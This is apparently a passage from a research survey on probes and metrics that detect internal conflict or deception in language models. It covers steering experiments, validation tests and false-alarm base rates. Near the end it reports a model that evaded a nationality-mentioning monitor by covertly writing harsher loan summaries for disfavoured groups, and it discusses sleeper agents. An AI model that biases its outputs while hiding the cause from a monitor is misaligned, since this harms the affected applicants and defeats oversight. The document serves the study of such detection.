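The label-free probes found nearly the same direction on every dataset, while the supervised directions were mostly unrelated across datasets. This is encouraging for label-free metrics, but the datasets all shared a template, so the result shows transfer to new subjects, not to new wording. The contrast pairs also made the judgement salient, and the three-challenges study found that label-free methods do much worse when something else is more salient.

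The success of the label-free probes also depended on the layer. Their F1 was about 0.5 in the early layers and then jumped to about 0.8, whereas the supervised probes improved gradually. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the judgement must become the most salient difference before a label-free probe can find it.

The human labels show which text people preferred, not what the model represented. The probes agree better with people, which makes them useful for rating texts, but this doesn't show that they measure the model's own preference more accurately than a direct question does. When the researchers removed either probe's direction from the activations at every layer, the models' F1 on the chatbot conversations changed by at most 0.03, so the models don't seem to rely on these directions when they judge.

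### Pushing a model off its task

Experimenters can also create a disturbance inside the model, so they know exactly its direction, strength and timing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters to explain everyday and technical tasks. They added the direction of an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature to the residual stream at every token of the reply. They set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100.

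In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. It restarted this way in 7.4% of steered replies, and 3.8% of all steered replies contained a restart that improved the answer. The smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 replies across the models.

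Off-topic text alone can cause a restart, so the restarts don't necessarily come from detecting the disturbance itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered Llama model the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. To find out what a conflict metric responds to, experimenters would have to test it with and without steering, and with and without off-topic text.

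After a natural restart, something besides the text may help the model stay on topic. With steering still active, continuations scored 54.5 after a natural restart, compared with 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage written without steering and 8.7 with no such passage. The wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary passage does, so these scores don't prove that an internal mechanism is involved.

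The researchers also identified 26 features that might be involved in restarts. Setting them to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic parts of restarted replies as in replies without a restart. But about half of them tended to be more active when the text was on topic, so the set isn't a clean detector of off-topic text.

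Steering resembles a natural conflict because the user's question and the added direction compete for the same output. But the added direction comes from outside the model and may produce activations that never occur in normal use. A Mahalanobis distance could detect these unusual activations even if the model had no competing answers. Steering can also be strong enough to override the original task completely, leaving no conflict.

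Varying the steering strength is one way to separate these possibilities. Restarts were most common at a moderate strength and became rarer as the output broke down. A measure of unusual activations should keep rising with strength, while a measure of conflict might rise and then fall. Sham interventions, which follow the same procedure without the real change, are another useful control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) combined sham interventions with graded strengths in small open models. A linear probe detected real interventions well above chance, but the models' own reports did not.

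### What a metric has to pass

These experiments suggest five tests for a label-free metric:

- New wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one arithmetic task transferred only weakly to factual statements. When the prompt told the model to assess whether a statement was true, the AUROC rose to 0.96. A metric should work with several instructions, including ones its developers didn't choose.
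- New models. Honest answers had a higher average residual rank in Qwen2.5-7B (0.198) than lies had in the smaller GPT-2 (0.165), so a threshold from one model would be useless for the other. Even further training can matter. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.
- New kinds of conflict. Changing a few words isn't enough. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) excludes whole tasks from training, such as translation and language detection, so the test prompts differ in both their constraints and their structure. The metric may also need more than one layer, since Yang and colleagues found that different conflicts between documents become detectable at different depths.
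- Matched difficulty and uncertainty. The cases with and without a conflict should be equally hard for the model, and its output probabilities equally spread out. Xu and colleagues have yet to show that their conflict score passes this test.
- An intervention. Removing the conflict should lower the reading and change the behaviour in the expected way. Deleting the document that contradicts the model's memory is a simple example.

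Nyoma also trained a labelled probe, and the results show why the intervention matters. The probe detected lies across three model families with an average AUROC of 0.93. But adding a deception direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations didn't make it tell a plausible lie in any of eight cases, and subtracting the direction never restored a truthful answer, so the probe's reading remains only a correlation. An early count had scored adding the direction as successful in all eight cases because it accepted any answer without the correct word, including nonsense.

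Yang and colleagues' validation of their balance score is a good example to follow, although the score isn't calculated from activations. It measures how evenly a summary draws on several conflicting documents. The score agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.50 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Removing the document with the highest estimated contribution reduced the probability of the summary much more than removing the one with the lowest. Replacing the small model that calculates the score changed the values but hardly changed the ranking of the tested models. The three checks address different errors, so passing all of them is more convincing than a high result on any one.

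### Rare conflicts and false alarms

A metric could pass all of these tests and still produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of transcripts contain a conflict, and the metric detects a share $d$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a conflict, and the metric has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million transcripts would contain 100 conflicts, and the metric would find 99 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 other transcripts. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, would be correct.

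For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 ordinary transcripts with no false alarms. Most validation sets are far too small. In Phi-3-mini, for example, the residual ranks of 34 honest answers didn't overlap with those of the lies, but with so few answers the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. At that rate, about one alert in 800 would be real.

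The metric could still be useful for choosing which transcripts to examine, since the roughly 1% it flags would contain nearly all the conflicts. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about half of the transcripts that both detectors flagged would contain real conflicts. But detectors that use the same activations tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence.

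### Misbehaviour without a conflict

A conflict metric cannot detect misbehaviour that involves no conflict, however well it has been validated. A model may act badly without representing its conduct as wrong, in which case its activations contain no contradiction for the metric to detect.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a learned reflex to write about some nationalities in a harsher tone than a plan to hide its reasons. A model with such a reflex needn't represent the summaries as unfair.

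They raise the same question about sleeper agents, which may simply produce a trained response to the trigger. A probe that detects this response wouldn't necessarily detect a model that deceives people in pursuit of a goal. Their extreme case is a model that is a huge table of stored replies. Some of the replies might deceive people, but nothing in the table would distinguish them from the others.

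Labelling these cases as conflicts wouldn't help, because a metric that gives them a low score is measuring conflict correctly. A low score could therefore mean that the model is behaving well, that the metric has missed a conflict, or that the model is behaving badly without one. Researchers can sometimes tell these apart by testing the model's behaviour. In the loan example, they could submit the same application with different nationalities and compare the summaries.
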